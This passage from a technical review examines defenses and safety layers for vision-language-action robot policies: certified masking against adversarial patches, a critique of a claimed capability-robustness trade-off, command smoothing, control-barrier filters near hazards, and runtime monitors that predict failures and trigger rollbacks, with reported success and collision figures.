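It isn't clear why the wrapper hurts performance so much. Noise alone may not be the reason, because the policy in the third row averaged 94.8% over the 21 disturbances, four of which were similar random noise. The vote may contribute, because in the standard procedure the smoothed classifier abstains when no option wins clearly, and a robot without an action would presumably stand still and block the others.

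The robustness Ahmed kept came from training, which did not visibly reduce clean performance. Each test covered 120 robots, so clean rates of 95.0% to 96.7% differ by only one or two robots. The grid is tiny, though, and Ahmed did not test larger maps or teams.

### Masking the image many times

Noise-based guarantees cannot cover an adversarial patch, because a patch changes a few pixels by a large amount. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 7,500 color values. If each is scaled from 0 to 1, shifting them all by half their range moves the image a Euclidean distance of 43. Even when a policy gives the same output on 100,000 noisy copies of an image, the certified radius is only about 3.8 times the noise's standard deviation. Covering the patch would therefore take noise with a standard deviation about 11 times a pixel's full range, which would leave the image unusable to any policy.

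*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead certifies robot policies against patches by covering parts of the image, an idea adapted from PatchCleanser, a defense for image classifiers. It uses a fixed set of K masks, positioned so that for any patch up to a chosen size, at least one mask hides it completely, and the defense doesn't need to identify which one.

For each decision, CertVLA applies one mask and records the action chunk that the policy predicts. It then adds each of the K masks in turn on top of the first and has the policy predict again. If all K new predictions are close to the recorded one, the arm executes the recorded chunk. If any differs too much, CertVLA starts again with another first mask.

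One of the second masks must have hidden the patch, so with that mask in place the policy receives the same masked image as it would have without the patch. The executed chunk agreed with every prediction, including the one made from that image, so it must be close to something the policy would have produced without the attack. The argument holds whatever the patch looks like, even if the attacker knows how the defense works.

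The defense guarantees only that the executed movement is close to the one the policy would choose for a clean image with two areas blanked out. That choice may be bad if one of those areas contained the bowl. To guarantee that the task succeeds, Lu and colleagues must also assume that movements this close to the masked predictions always complete it.

They set the threshold for "close" using clean episodes, meaning those with no attack. They scale the disagreement for each pair of masks by how much that pair normally changes the action, then choose a threshold that a new clean episode should exceed at some point with a probability of at most α. Their main tests use α = 0.5, so up to half of clean episodes may contain a decision the defense cannot certify. When this happens, the arm still executes the best candidate found so far, but without a guarantee. A smaller α would reduce that share,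 but only by letting the predictions disagree more.

The table shows the share of LIBERO tasks that four policies completed with CertVLA on and a patch in view. An episode counts as certified only if it succeeded and every decision passed the check.

| Policy | Success, all suites | Certified success, all suites | Success, Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, retrained on masked images | 94.0% | 82.5% | 88% |
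| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 86% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% | 74% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% | 86% |

OpenVLA-OFT's certified rate is surprisingly high. With α = 0.5, the threshold is about the median score of the clean calibration episodes, so only about half of similar episodes should pass throughout. Under attack, at least 94% passed throughout, which suggests that the test episodes were easier to certify than the calibration ones.

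The main results don't include the defended policies' success rates without a patch in view, so any drop caused by the defense has to be inferred. If a patch doesn't help a defended policy, its success rate without one should be at least as high as the figures in the table. The best current policies score about 97% on LIBERO, which would put the average drop for OpenVLA-OFT at no more than about three percentage points. The drop could be larger for π0, which completed 74% of Long tasks in these results, compared with 85% when undefended and unattacked in the *Phantom Menace* tests, although the two setups differed.

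On a physical arm doing a pick-and-place task, π0.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials without the patch or the defense, four with the patch, and six with both the patch and CertVLA. Three of those six successes were certified. A rise from four to six in ten trials could easily be due to chance, and again there were no trials of the defense without the patch.

The clearest drawback is the amount of computing required. Lu and colleagues' algorithm starts with one prediction from the unmasked image. With K masks, it needs K + 2 model runs in total if the first mask passes, and K² + K + 1 if every mask fails at the last check. One of their tests used an 8-by-8 set of 64 masks, so each action chunk would need between 66 and 4,161 runs. At 49 ms per run, the network time in *When to Switch*, that takes between 3 seconds and more than 3 minutes. At the 405 ms that π0.5 took on NVIDIA's robot computer,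 the minimum is 27 seconds. Running many masked images at once would shorten the wait but require more hardware.

Using fewer masks would save time, but each would have to be larger to leave no gaps, and larger masks hide more of the scene. When Lu and colleagues replaced many small masks with fewer large ones, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell substantially. To keep the guarantee, the designer therefore has to accept either longer waits or more failed tasks.

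### Does robustness have to cost performance?

Smoothing and masking both give the policy a worse view of the scene, so a loss of performance seems natural. In *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, Tai (2026) makes the stronger claim that every VLA policy must give up some capability to gain robustness. If that were true, no training method could eliminate the loss.

Tai's theorem uses mutual information, written I(U; V), which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. Entropy, written H(U), is the most that anything can reveal about U. Let X be the camera image and instruction, A\* the expert's action and A the policy's action. An attacker adds δ to produce the altered image X′, and the policy responds with A′. Then:

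I(A\*; A) + I(A; A′) − I(A; δ) ≤ H(A\*) + I(X; X′)

The first term is capability, which is how much information the policy's action contains about the expert's. The next two terms make up robustness, which is how much of the original action remains after the attack, minus how much information the action contains about the attack. Tai describes the right-hand side as a fixed budget that capability and robustness must share.

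The proof takes three steps:

1. I(A\*; A) ≤ H(A\*), because nothing can reveal more about the expert's action than there is to know.
2. I(A; A′) ≤ I(X; X′), because the policy computes A from X and A′ from X′, and computation cannot add information that its inputs did not share.
3. −I(A; δ) ≤ 0, because mutual information is never negative.

Adding the three lines gives the theorem. The proof is correct, but it only adds a limit on capability to a separate limit on robustness, which doesn't establish a trade-off. Similarly, a student who can score at most 100 in mathematics and 100 in history can score at most 200 in total, but this doesn't mean that studying history lowers the mathematics score. A trade-off would require a combined limit lower than the sum of the separate ones.

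In Tai's example of a case that reaches the limit, the correct action is to repeat the input, the policy does so, and the disturbance is random noise unrelated to the input. Capability and robustness are then both at their maximum.

For real policies, the budget is even further from forcing a choice between matching the expert and resisting attack. For OpenVLA on LIBERO, H(A\*) is about 26 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A policy that always matched the expert and never changed its action under attack would score at most about 26 on each measure, or 52 in total. The budget is roughly 2,900 to 6,000 nats, depending on the strength of the attack. Tai acknowledges that this leaves thousands of nats of slack and derives a tighter budget from what the policy's vision network passes on. For a medium-strength attack, the tighter budget is 86 to 142 nats, still more than the perfect policy's 52.

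Tai also checked the inequality in 308 cases and found no violations. Since the inequality is a theorem, and a loose one, those checks couldn't show whether a trade-off exists. Tsipras and colleagues proved a conflict between accuracy and robustness in 2019, but for classifiers on particular kinds of data.

Tai's introduction states, without a source, that adversarial fine-tuning usually lowers clean accuracy by 5–15%. The losses measured in the work described so far are smaller. Retraining led to an average loss of 1.4 points in *Phantom Menace* and no measurable loss in Ahmed's robots. These results don't show that robustness never reduces performance, and experiments are still needed to determine the size of any loss.

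### Smoothing commands over time

The simplest filter for output smoothing mixes each new command aₜ with the filter's previous output:

sₜ = αaₜ + (1 − α)sₜ₋₁

This α is a weight between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the α in CertVLA. A smaller α makes the motion smoother but also makes the robot follow its commands later. Suppose the commanded position advances by c at every step, so that aₜ = ct, and the output follows L steps behind, so that sₜ = c(t − L). Substituting both into the formula gives L = (1 − α)/α. With α = 0.2, the lag is four steps, or 200 ms for an arm that runs at 20 steps a second.

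| α | Lag at 20 steps a second | Distance behind at 5 cm/s | Random jitter that remains | Steps to complete 90% of a sudden correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 ms | 2.5 mm | 58% | 4 |
| 0.2 | 200 ms | 10 mm | 33% | 11 |
| 0.1 | 450 ms | 22.5 mm | 23% | 22 |

The filter reduces jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. If a new action chunk begins 10 mm away from where the last one ended, an arm with α = 0.2 moves 2 mm toward it in the first step instead of jumping the full 10 mm. Smoother motion puts less stress on the gears and is less likely to shake an object out of the gripper. The filter would also help a policy that uses Kumar and colleagues' method, since fresh noise at every step tends to make its commands jitter.

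Smoothing makes corrections take effect late. Unlike with pure latency, the arm starts to respond at once, but with α = 0.2 it needs 11 steps, or 550 ms, to complete 90% of a sudden correction. Like other delays, this lag does the most harm when the target is moving or the task allows little error. If the arm trails behind, the policy may command a larger movement to compensate, and the arm may then overshoot.

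Designers can avoid some of the lag when the policy predicts action chunks. The later commands in a chunk are already known, so the filter can average over steps before and after the current one, which removes the lag on a steady ramp. It can't do this at the end of a chunk, where the policy hasn't predicted the next commands yet and the jumps tend to be largest.

The filter is a weak defense against attacks. It reduces the effect of a single bad command, but not of a patch that pushes the arm the same way at every step, because averaging doesn't change a constant error. Many VLA policies command a small displacement at each step instead of a position. With these policies, even a single bad command has its full effect, spread over more steps.

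The filter also delays stopping when commands specify displacements. If an arm is moving at 5 cm/s and the policy commands zero movement, a filter with α = 0.2 keeps sending shrinking fractions of the earlier commands, and the arm travels another 10 mm. An emergency stop should therefore bypass the filter.

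## Filters that correct a robot's commands near hazards

Unlike a smoothing filter, an action filter doesn't change safe commands, so it reduces performance mostly when the robot has to work right next to a hazard.

### One switch to operate, one to avoid

Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, tested a filter on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot whose arms the operator controlled through a virtual-reality headset. Two safety switches of the same kind hung side by side on a wall. The operator had to work the handle of one with a rigid tool on the robot's right wrist, without touching the other. The switches in the study carried no current, but in a working substation, moving the wrong switch could energize a circuit that someone is repairing.

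The filter has to allow contact with one object and forbid it with a similar one nearby. While the robot stands still, its head camera records about 900 color and depth images. The researchers mark the cabinets and parts of the wall in the image, and software fits a box around each. The operator then chooses a target switch, and the filter drops its box. The boxes around the other switch and two areas of wall remain off-limits. They stay fixed from then on, and the filter tracks the tool using the arm's joint sensors.

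### The barrier condition

The method uses a control barrier function h(x), where x is the robot's state. The safe set contains every state with h(x) ≥ 0. At the switches, h is the distance from the tool to a forbidden box minus a 5 cm margin, so a state is in the safe set when the tool is at least 5 cm from the box.

Checking only whether h has fallen below zero would be too late, because a moving arm cannot stop instantly. The barrier condition therefore limits how fast h may fall:

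dh/dt ≥ −kh

Here k is a positive constant. The arm may approach quickly when it is far from the hazard and h is large, but it may not approach at all at the boundary, where h is zero. A robot that starts in the safe set and always meets this condition stays there, because h can shrink toward zero but cannot become negative.

At each control step, the safe set Ω contains the commands that meet this condition for every hazard, and the filter picks the one closest to the operator's command. In the switching study, a command is a list of speeds for the 14 arm joints, and the condition applies to all eight corners of the tool. Control steps are 20 ms apart, and h may fall by at most 35% per step. If the tool is at the boundary and the operator keeps pushing inward, the arm returns to its starting position and waits until the operator recalibrates and restarts it.

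The guarantee holds only if the model puts every hazard in the right place and the arm follows its commands.

### When the margin is wider than the gap

Suppose a tool moves in a straight line toward a hazard and must press a button on the way. The tool starts 100 mm from the hazard and the margin is 50 mm, so h starts at 50 mm. The table shows the shortest time the filter allows for reaching the button, under two limits on how much h may fall per 20 ms step. Liu and colleagues used a limit of 35% on the physical robot and 5% for most objects in simulation.

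| Button's distance from the hazard | h at the button | Time at 35% per step | Time at 5% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mm | 10 mm | 0.08 s | 0.64 s |
| 51 mm | 1 mm | 0.20 s | 1.54 s |
| 40 mm | −10 mm | never | never |

In the last row, the tool stops 10 mm short of the button however long the operator tries. A more skilled operator or a faster computer wouldn't help, because the filter blocks every command that leads to the button. Exempting the target, as Liu and colleagues do, removes the margin around the target but not the margin around its neighbor.

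Engineers can shrink the margin only as far as their sensors allow. Suppose the tool must stay at least c from the hazard, and the measured position of the hazard may be wrong by up to e. The margin must then be at least c + e. The error can also make the hazard look closer to the button than it is. If the true gap between button and hazard is g, the measured gap may be only g − e, so the tool is sure to reach the button only if

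g − e ≥ c + e, or g ≥ c + 2e

Each extra millimetre of sensing error therefore adds two millimetres to the gap the task needs. With a required clearance of 20 mm, the task needs a 40 mm gap if the error is 10 mm and a 50 mm gap if the error is 15 mm.

The margin must also cover the arm's delay in following commands. In the switching study, the commanded position stayed at least 50.00 mm from every forbidden box, but the measured position came within 49.04 mm of one.

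A finer map of the surroundings allows tighter margins but takes longer to compute. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) divides the workspace into cubes and marks each as free or occupied. A cube counts as occupied even if an object fills only part of it, so large cubes make obstacles look bigger than they are. Processing a map took 6.5 ms with 3 cm cubes, 262 ms with 1 cm cubes and 2 seconds with 0.5 cm cubes. Using 1 cm cubes only around the task and 3 cm cubes elsewhere took 8.5 ms.

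### Results at the switches

Liu and colleagues ran 12 attempts, six from each of two standing positions. Each time, the operator first tried to operate the target switch, then deliberately pushed the tool toward the other one. The tool operated the right switch in ten attempts and never operated the wrong one. The two failures happened when the operator swapped the target and the tool couldn't reach the new one from where the robot stood.

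The filter modified 8.45% of eligible commands in the first position and 26.78% in the second, where the robot stood closer to the wall. Both figures include the deliberate pushes toward the wrong switch, so they are not false intervention rates. Corrections made before the tool got closest to its target better indicate how much the filter hindered the task. There were none in the first position. In the second, the filter corrected 46, 583 and 4 commands in three of the attempts, and in two of these it also sent the arm back to its starting position. At 50 steps a second, 583 commands take about 12 seconds. The filter delayed all three attempts, but they still succeeded.

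The arm also froze 158 times because the software had no acceptable command ready. Of these pauses, 148 lasted at most two steps, but one lasted 8.7 seconds and another 61 seconds. The longest began when the tool moved past the edge of the forbidden box, where the distance calculation failed. The software had no timeout, so the arm stayed still until the operator intervened.

Computing time was a smaller problem. The filter took 5.5 to 5.7 ms per step on average, though the slowest step took 22.2 ms, longer than the 20 ms available for the whole loop.

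The study gives no completion times, and the physical robot never ran without the filter, so the filter's effect on performance is unknown. In a separate simulation that does include a comparison, a G1 had to press a button with its index finger without touching two neighboring buttons or letting other parts of its hand touch the target or its guard. Each method received the same nine sets of recorded commands and button positions.

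| Method | Pressed the button and withdrew | Did so without forbidden contact |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Filter that exempts the whole target | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Filter that exempts only fingertip contact | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Fingertip exemption plus limits on direction | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

Exempting the whole target, as the filter on the physical robot does, let the middle finger press on the button's guard. Exempting only the fingertip made the task fail in three runs, in two of which the filter found no permitted command. Adding limits on the finger's direction kept it centered on the button, and every press succeeded again. A well-designed filter didn't reduce task completion in this simulation, but it was given the exact position of every object.

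The researchers also moved the button panel without updating the filter's map, shifting it 30 mm sideways in one run and rotating it 5° in another. The finger still pressed the button after the shift, but after the rotation it completed its movements without pressing anything. The robot made no forbidden contact in either run.

Choosing where the robot should stand involved the same conflict between margin and reach. At one candidate position, the arm's starting pose was 4.92 cm from the forbidden switch, just inside the margin, so returning to it left the arm inside the margin. Moving the robot back about 19 cm fixed this but put the other switch out of reach.

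### When filtering raises success

At the switches, a person could see that the filter had blocked the arm and try another route, but a VLA policy may not be able to do this. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a barrier filter to π0.5 and built SafeLIBERO, a version of LIBERO with an obstacle near the target or in the arm's path. A vision-language model identifies the most dangerous obstacle at the start, software fits an ellipsoid around it, and the filter keeps the gripper away from it.

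Several groups have since tested other filters in similar simulations. Wilkinson and colleagues' filter protects the whole arm and anything it holds. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) updates the position of every object at each step, so it can follow moving obstacles. The filter in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) also protects more of the arm than just the gripper. The table shows the percentage of episodes with a collision and the percentage in which the robot completed its task, whether or not it hit something.

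| Filter and test | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, filter | Success, no filter | Success, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSA, tested by Hu and colleagues | 82.9 | 31.1 | 57.8 | 67.5 |
| VLSA, retested by Wilkinson and colleagues | 76.9 | 27.0 | 49.1 | 68.1 |
| Whole-arm filter, Wilkinson and colleagues | 76.9 | 8.8 | 49.1 | 55.5 |
| Park and colleagues, still obstacles | 82.3 | 27.4 | 56.4 | 69.3 |
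| Park and colleagues, moving obstacles | 76.3 | 26.9 | 69.4 | 69.1 |
| *Multi-Link Safety Filtering*, moving obstacles | 65.6 | 27.3 | 62.9 | 61.4 |

When the obstacles were stationary, every filter raised the average success rate. Hu and colleagues explain that an unfiltered arm often knocks over an obstacle, which then hides the object the robot needs. Preventing the collision keeps the task possible. But every scene contained a hazard, so these figures measure the filter's net effect, not the safety tax.

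Some suites had losses that don't show in the averages. On Long, VLSA lowered success from 54.3% to 46.3% in Hu and colleagues' test, and Park and colleagues' filter lowered it by 9.5 to 18 points. The filters may have lowered success partly because they treated the wrong objects as hazards. When Park and colleagues' filter can't identify which object the policy is reaching for, it treats everything as an obstacle, including the target. A simpler filter that got the obstacle's true position from the simulator caused no loss on Long when obstacles stood still. VLSA also caused no loss on Long in Wilkinson and colleagues' retest, which supplied the obstacle's true identity but also changed the control rate and the success criteria.

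Even a filter with perfect information can still reduce task success. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested a filter that used an exact simulator to predict the results of each action. The filter made every policy safer, but π0.5's success rate on Long fell from 88% to 83%.

Stricter protection can also keep a robot from completing its task. With Wilkinson and colleagues' whole-arm filter, there were about a third as many collisions as with VLSA, but the filter lowered success on the Object suite from 49.5% to 39.0%. In some failures, the policy repeatedly attempted to pick up an object that the filter prevented the robot from touching. The share of episodes completed without a collision still rose on that suite, from 20.8% to 38.2%.

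The filters differ widely in computing time. VLSA's correction takes 0.36 ms per step because it analyzes the scene only once. Park and colleagues' filter takes 49.3 ms to follow every object, nearly all of the 50 ms available per step. The policy takes another 30 ms on average, so the filter and policy can keep up only if they run in parallel.

### Teaching the policy to recover

Some failures came from corrections that pushed the arm into positions absent from the training data. Hu and colleagues saw arms rise higher than in that data to avoid an obstacle, then behave erratically.

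Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, measured this effect on a physical arm with a VLSA-type filter. An obstacle blocked the direct route in every attempt. They trained two policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on 200 human demonstrations per task. In one version, all demonstrations took the direct route. In the others, 150 of the 200 took varied routes, either with no obstacle or around one. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts, with 20 attempts per figure.

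| Policy and task | Direct routes, no filter | Direct routes, filter | Varied routes, filter | Routes around obstacles, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge into basket | 30 | 5 | 65 | 75 |
| π0.5, close drawer | 45 | 5 | 75 | 90 |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge into basket | 35 | 40 | 75 | 75 |
| GR00T N1.5, close drawer | 70 | 40 | 70 | 90 |

The arm hit the obstacle in every attempt without the filter and in none with it, but π0.5 completed almost no tasks with the filter on. Training π0.5 on the same number of more varied demonstrations more than reversed this loss. Much of the loss therefore came from the policy's narrow training, not from the filter's limits on movement.

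The filter was still necessary after the varied training. When Huang and colleagues removed the filter, π0.5 hit the obstacle in 20% to 35% of attempts at the sponge task, and more often when the obstacles differed from those in training.

### Hazards described in words

A rule such as "don't spill the liquid" is hard to express in a filter based on distances. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a filter that accepts a rule written as a sentence, but they tested only simple rules such as "avoid the milk box" or "grasp the red cube".

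The filter uses the internal representation that π0.5 computes from the camera images, the robot's position and the written rule. A neural network called a critic estimates how safe the robot will be at its worst future moment if it makes the proposed movement and acts as safely as possible afterward. The filter allows the movement if this estimate is high enough and otherwise replaces it in one of two ways. The slower mode samples many alternative movements and picks the one closest to the original from those the critic rates as safe. The faster mode uses the output of a second network trained only for safety. Both modes rely on learned estimates, so neither can guarantee that the robot obeys the rule.

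The slower mode takes about 220 ms per step, more than four times the 50 ms available. The faster mode takes about 43 ms. The table compares the two modes over 50 simulated scenes per task, with camera images as input. For the wiping task, success is the share of dirt removed.

| Result | No filter | Slower mode | Faster mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block: success | 100% | 40% | 46% |
| Moving a block: collisions | 76% | 46% | 44% |
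| Wiping a table: success | 62% | 6% | 5% |
| Wiping a table: collisions | 84% | 72% | 66% |
| Stacking three blocks in order: success | 0% | 52% | 33% |

The simulator paused while the filter computed, so the slower mode's results don't reflect its delay. A physical arm that waited for the filter would complete fewer than five steps a second instead of 20. The faster mode succeeded about as often as the slower one at moving a block and wiping, but did much worse at stacking. Without a filter, stacking always failed because the controller didn't follow the required order.

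Most of the loss would remain even with better cameras. When the simulator supplied the exact position of every object, the slower mode still cut the success rate from 100% to 60% for moving a block and from 62% to 9% for wiping. The robot's basic controller followed a fixed plan, so the robot often jittered in front of an obstacle instead of going around it.

Compared with the filter at the switches, the learned filter was also less reliable at allowing one contact while forbidding another. Tabbara and colleagues placed two objects in each scene, set the filter to avoid one, and had the controller move toward each in separate runs. In the block-moving scenes, the robot touched the permitted object in 74% of runs and the forbidden one in 26%. With objects that were not in the filter's training data, the figures were 60% and 52%.

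## Monitors that predict failure and make the robot back up

An action filter can leave a robot stuck in front of an obstacle. A runtime monitor can instead trigger a fallback that backs the robot away. The monitors in this section check for the robot's mistakes, unlike those on the motor production line described next, which detect people.

### How SafeLoop works

*SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that moves the arm back to an earlier position when it predicts failure, then lets the unchanged policy try again.

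The monitor is a neural network that takes recent camera frames, the joint positions, the instruction and the proposed action. It outputs two numbers for each of two kinds of hazard. Body hazards include collisions, getting stuck and uncontrolled motion. Object hazards include dropping an object, toppling it or disturbing something that isn't part of the task. The first number is the probability of a hazard within a set number of steps. The second is the time left until the hazard, scaled so that 0 means now and 1 means none within that period.

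A second, much smaller network reads these numbers about once a second and picks one of three responses:

- **Continue:** the policy carries on.
- **Save a checkpoint:** the software stores the current joint positions and their predicted risk.
- **Roll back:** the software picks the saved checkpoint with the lowest risk, plans a collision-free path to it and moves the arm there. The policy then starts again from that position.

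Lou and colleagues trained this second network by trial and error in simulation, rewarding it for finished tasks and penalizing it for hazards and needless interventions.

A rollback can help because many VLA policies choose their movements partly at random, so a second try may take another route. Moving the arm back also matters because an arm wedged against an object often can't free itself with a new action from the same position. When Lou and colleagues had π0 draw a new action without moving back first, body hazards occurred in 16.6% of attempts, compared with 5.2% with rollback.

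Rollback can't put a dropped object back, and the policy may repeat its mistake afterward. Checking only once a second also leaves time for something to go wrong between checks.

### Fewer hazards, similar success

Lou and colleagues tested SafeLoop with three policies on 24 LIBERO tasks, using 16 attempts per task. Hazards fell by roughly 70%. With OpenVLA-OFT, the share of attempts with a body hazard fell from 22.9% to 5.7%, while the success rate barely changed, from 67.7% to 68.2%.

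The next table compares SafeLoop with alternatives, all using π0. Two rows use the failure detector from *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025), with either stopping or retreating as the fallback. The figures are percentages of attempts.

| Method | Success | Body hazard | Object hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 alone | 59.4 | 20.8 | 30.2 |
| New action without moving back | 60.4 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| Rollback at fixed risk thresholds | 58.3 | 7.3 | 8.9 |
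| SAFE, then stop | 56.3 | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| SAFE, then backtrack | 58.0 | 4.4 | 9.9 |
| SafeLoop | 59.6 | 5.2 | 6.8 |

With 384 attempts per row, chance alone can move a success rate by about five points, so the table can't establish which method completes the most tasks. SafeLoop's steady success rate also doesn't prove that its false interventions are harmless, because tasks rescued from accidents could offset others lost to needless rollbacks, as with the action filters. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare only attempts in which the policy causes no hazard on its own.

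Lou and colleagues don't report how often the robot rolled back or how long the rollbacks took, so the extra time is unknown. The success rates don't fully reflect it either, because the limit on an attempt's length counts only the policy's own steps. Repeating the movement after a retreat counts toward that limit, but the retreat itself doesn't. With SAFE, by contrast, they found that backtracking added steps and could make an attempt run out of time.

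Alarms seem to have been common. In another variant, the robot halted for good as soon as the monitor detected risk, and success fell to nearly zero, so the alarm must have gone off in almost every attempt that would otherwise have succeeded. SafeLoop's second network may ignore many of these alarms, and the robot can still finish the task after a rollback.

Lou and colleagues tested SafeLoop on a physical two-armed robot that folded cloth, stacked cups and put a toy in a drawer, with 25 attempts at each task. Hazards fell by about 78% on average, and the success rate stayed close to what it was without SafeLoop. These tests are too small to detect a drop of a few percentage points in the success rate.

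### Recognizing a failure or judging the next action

SAFE detects a failure in progress. Gu and colleagues noticed that when a VLA policy fails, its internal features tend to move into the same region regardless of the task. A small network turns these features into a failure score in less than 1 ms. In simulation, one version of SAFE gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one about 81% of the time on tasks it had trained on, and 78% of the time on new tasks.

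*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector and a predictor, either of which can raise the alarm. The detector checks the current camera images, and the predictor estimates the risk after the next few proposed actions, before the robot executes them. The detector takes 9.7 ms, and the predictor adds 14.1 ms to the policy's 67 ms.

Liu and colleagues compared the two monitors on LIBERO's Long suite. The false alarm rates below follow from each monitor's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm. The warning times assume 20 steps a second.

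| Policy and monitor | Failures detected | Successful runs with a false alarm | Average alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, SAFE | 49% | 12% | 1.3 s after the failure began |
| OpenVLA, ReAP | 81% | 27% | 2.2 s before |
| π0, SAFE | 84% | 11% | 0.5 s after |
| π0, ReAP | 78% | 5% | 1.2 s before |

ReAP warned earlier than SAFE with both policies, but with OpenVLA it also raised more than twice as many false alarms. SAFE's timing depends on its training labels, and Liu and colleagues retrained it with labels that favor early alarms. With ordinary labels, SAFE's balanced accuracy with OpenVLA was higher (80% instead of 69%), but its alarms came on average more than 90% of the way through a failed run.

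The warning times are approximate because a vision-language model estimated when each failure began. An early alarm may also be a false alarm in a run that happened to fail later. Diff-DAgger, another monitor in the comparison, warned earlier than ReAP with π0 and detected 99% of failures, but it raised an alarm in about 93% of successful runs. ReAP predicts only one step ahead for OpenVLA and ten steps, or half a second, for π0. Its average warnings are longer than that, so they must reflect early signs of trouble or false alarms rather than predictions of the failure itself.

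Gu and colleagues scored SAFE on runs they had already collected, including 780 on a physical arm. Liu and colleagues ran ReAP live on a two-armed robot but only logged its alarms. The alarms didn't affect the robot in either test, so a false alarm couldn't cause a delay and the tests can't measure the safety tax. Lou and colleagues did let SAFE control a simulated robot. π0's success rate was 3.1 points lower when SAFE could stop the robot than when there was no monitor, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

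### Predicting an image of the outcome

*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) checks every action chunk before the robot executes it. The policy is a world-action model, a network that proposes each chunk and generates camera images of the likely outcome. A small separate network then uses these images, the current images, the joint positions and the commands to estimate the risk. If the risk is too high, the arm moves back toward the position where the previous chunk began, and the policy proposes a new chunk. Three rejections in a row trigger a protective stop.

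Generating the images takes 29 ms per chunk, and processing and scoring them takes another 3 ms, which raises the time per decision from 92 to 124 ms. Using the images raised balanced accuracy on validation data from 84.9% to 89.7%. The gain was 7.9 points for drops and slips but only 2.6 for collisions, because the monitor can already detect most collisions from the commanded positions. A larger video model would have added another 1.7 points but taken 640 ms per chunk.

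The predicted images also helped when the monitor controlled a simulated robot. In 400 attempts at four tasks, the policy alone caused a hazard 27.0% of the time. A monitor without predicted images reduced this to 16.3%, and the full monitor reduced it to 9.8% while rejecting about the same share of chunks. The robot succeeded in 78.5% of attempts without a monitor and 81.8% with the full one. In a separate test on four tasks that were not in the monitor's training data, hazards fell less, from 29.8% to 17.3% of attempts.

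### Where to set the alarm

A monitor produces a score, and its designer chooses the threshold at which the score triggers an alarm. A lower threshold prevents more hazards but interrupts the robot more often. Shan and colleagues measured this trade-off over 160 simulated attempts per setting:

| Alarm threshold | Chunks rejected | Attempts with a hazard | Time spent retreating per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
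| No monitor | none | 24.4% | none |
| 0.60 | 3.1% | 12.5% | 1.0 s |
| 0.40 | 5.4% | 8.1% | 1.8 s |
| 0.30 | 9.8% | 5.6% | 3.2 s |

Each further reduction in hazards takes more time. Lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.40 adds about 0.2 seconds per attempt for each percentage point of hazards removed, and lowering it again to 0.30 adds almost 0.6 seconds per point.

Nearly four in five rejections in the 400-attempt test were false, even though the monitor was fairly accurate, because hazardous chunks were rare. The policy proposed 9,936 chunks, of which 178 were hazardous. The monitor rejected 146 of the hazardous chunks (82%) and 520 of the safe ones (5.3%).

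Designers can also set the threshold from the rate of false alarms they will accept. SAFE uses a method called conformal prediction, which calibrates the threshold on successful runs. In the version that Liu and colleagues set out, μ(t) is the average score at time t, and m(t) measures how much scores vary at that time. For each calibration run, the software finds the largest value of

(s(t) − μ(t)) / m(t)

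where s(t) is the run's score. It then picks a number q that only a chosen share α of the runs exceed, and sets the threshold at μ(t) + q × m(t). With α = 5%, about one successful run in 20 should raise a false alarm at any point. This holds only if future runs resemble the calibration runs, so a new task or a rearranged workspace can break it. The method also puts no limit on missed failures.

Taking the largest value over the whole run is essential because, with a separate 5% limit at each moment, different successful runs can cross the threshold at different moments, and far more than 5% may raise an alarm. Using two monitors together also raises the false alarm rate. ReAP calibrates its detector and predictor separately, so with α = 15% for each, the pair's target is a false alarm in at most 30% of successful runs. In one test at that setting, 21 of 75 successful OpenVLA runs (28%) raised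 a false alarm, compared with only 3 of 90 π0 runs.

### How false stops add up

Suppose a monitor has a 0.1% chance of a false stop at each control step, independent of every other step. The chance of at least one false stop in n steps is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If false alarms are independent, a monitor with a 0.1% false-alarm rate per step has about a 20% chance of raising at least one in a 220-step task, the limit in LIBERO's Spatial suite, and about a 41% chance in a 520-step task, the limit in the Long suite. Keeping the chance below 5% over 520 steps would require a rate of about 0.01% per step, or one in 10,000. Checking less often also lowers the chance, but the monitor then reacts later to real hazards. With the same 0.1% rate per check, a monitor that checks once every 20 steps makes 26 checks in 520 steps and has a 2.6% chance of a false alarm.

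In practice, false alarms are correlated, because successive camera images are nearly identical and a confusing view may last for many steps. If each false alarm lasts ten steps, the same 0.1% of steps contains only a tenth as many separate alarms. The chance of at least one false alarm in 520 steps is then about 5%, compared with 41% if alarms were independent.

However, a retry is less likely to help when rejections cluster. For example, a shiny cup that always triggers the alarm would stop the robot on every try. Shan and colleagues found that after a retreat, the policy often proposed a similar chunk again. In the 160 attempts at the 0.40 threshold, the monitor rejected 5.4% of chunks, and an attempt averaged 24 chunks. If rejections were independent, we would expect three in a row in about 0.6 of the 160 attempts, but it happened in three. This excess fits their observation, though the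 numbers are small and some tasks had more rejections than others.

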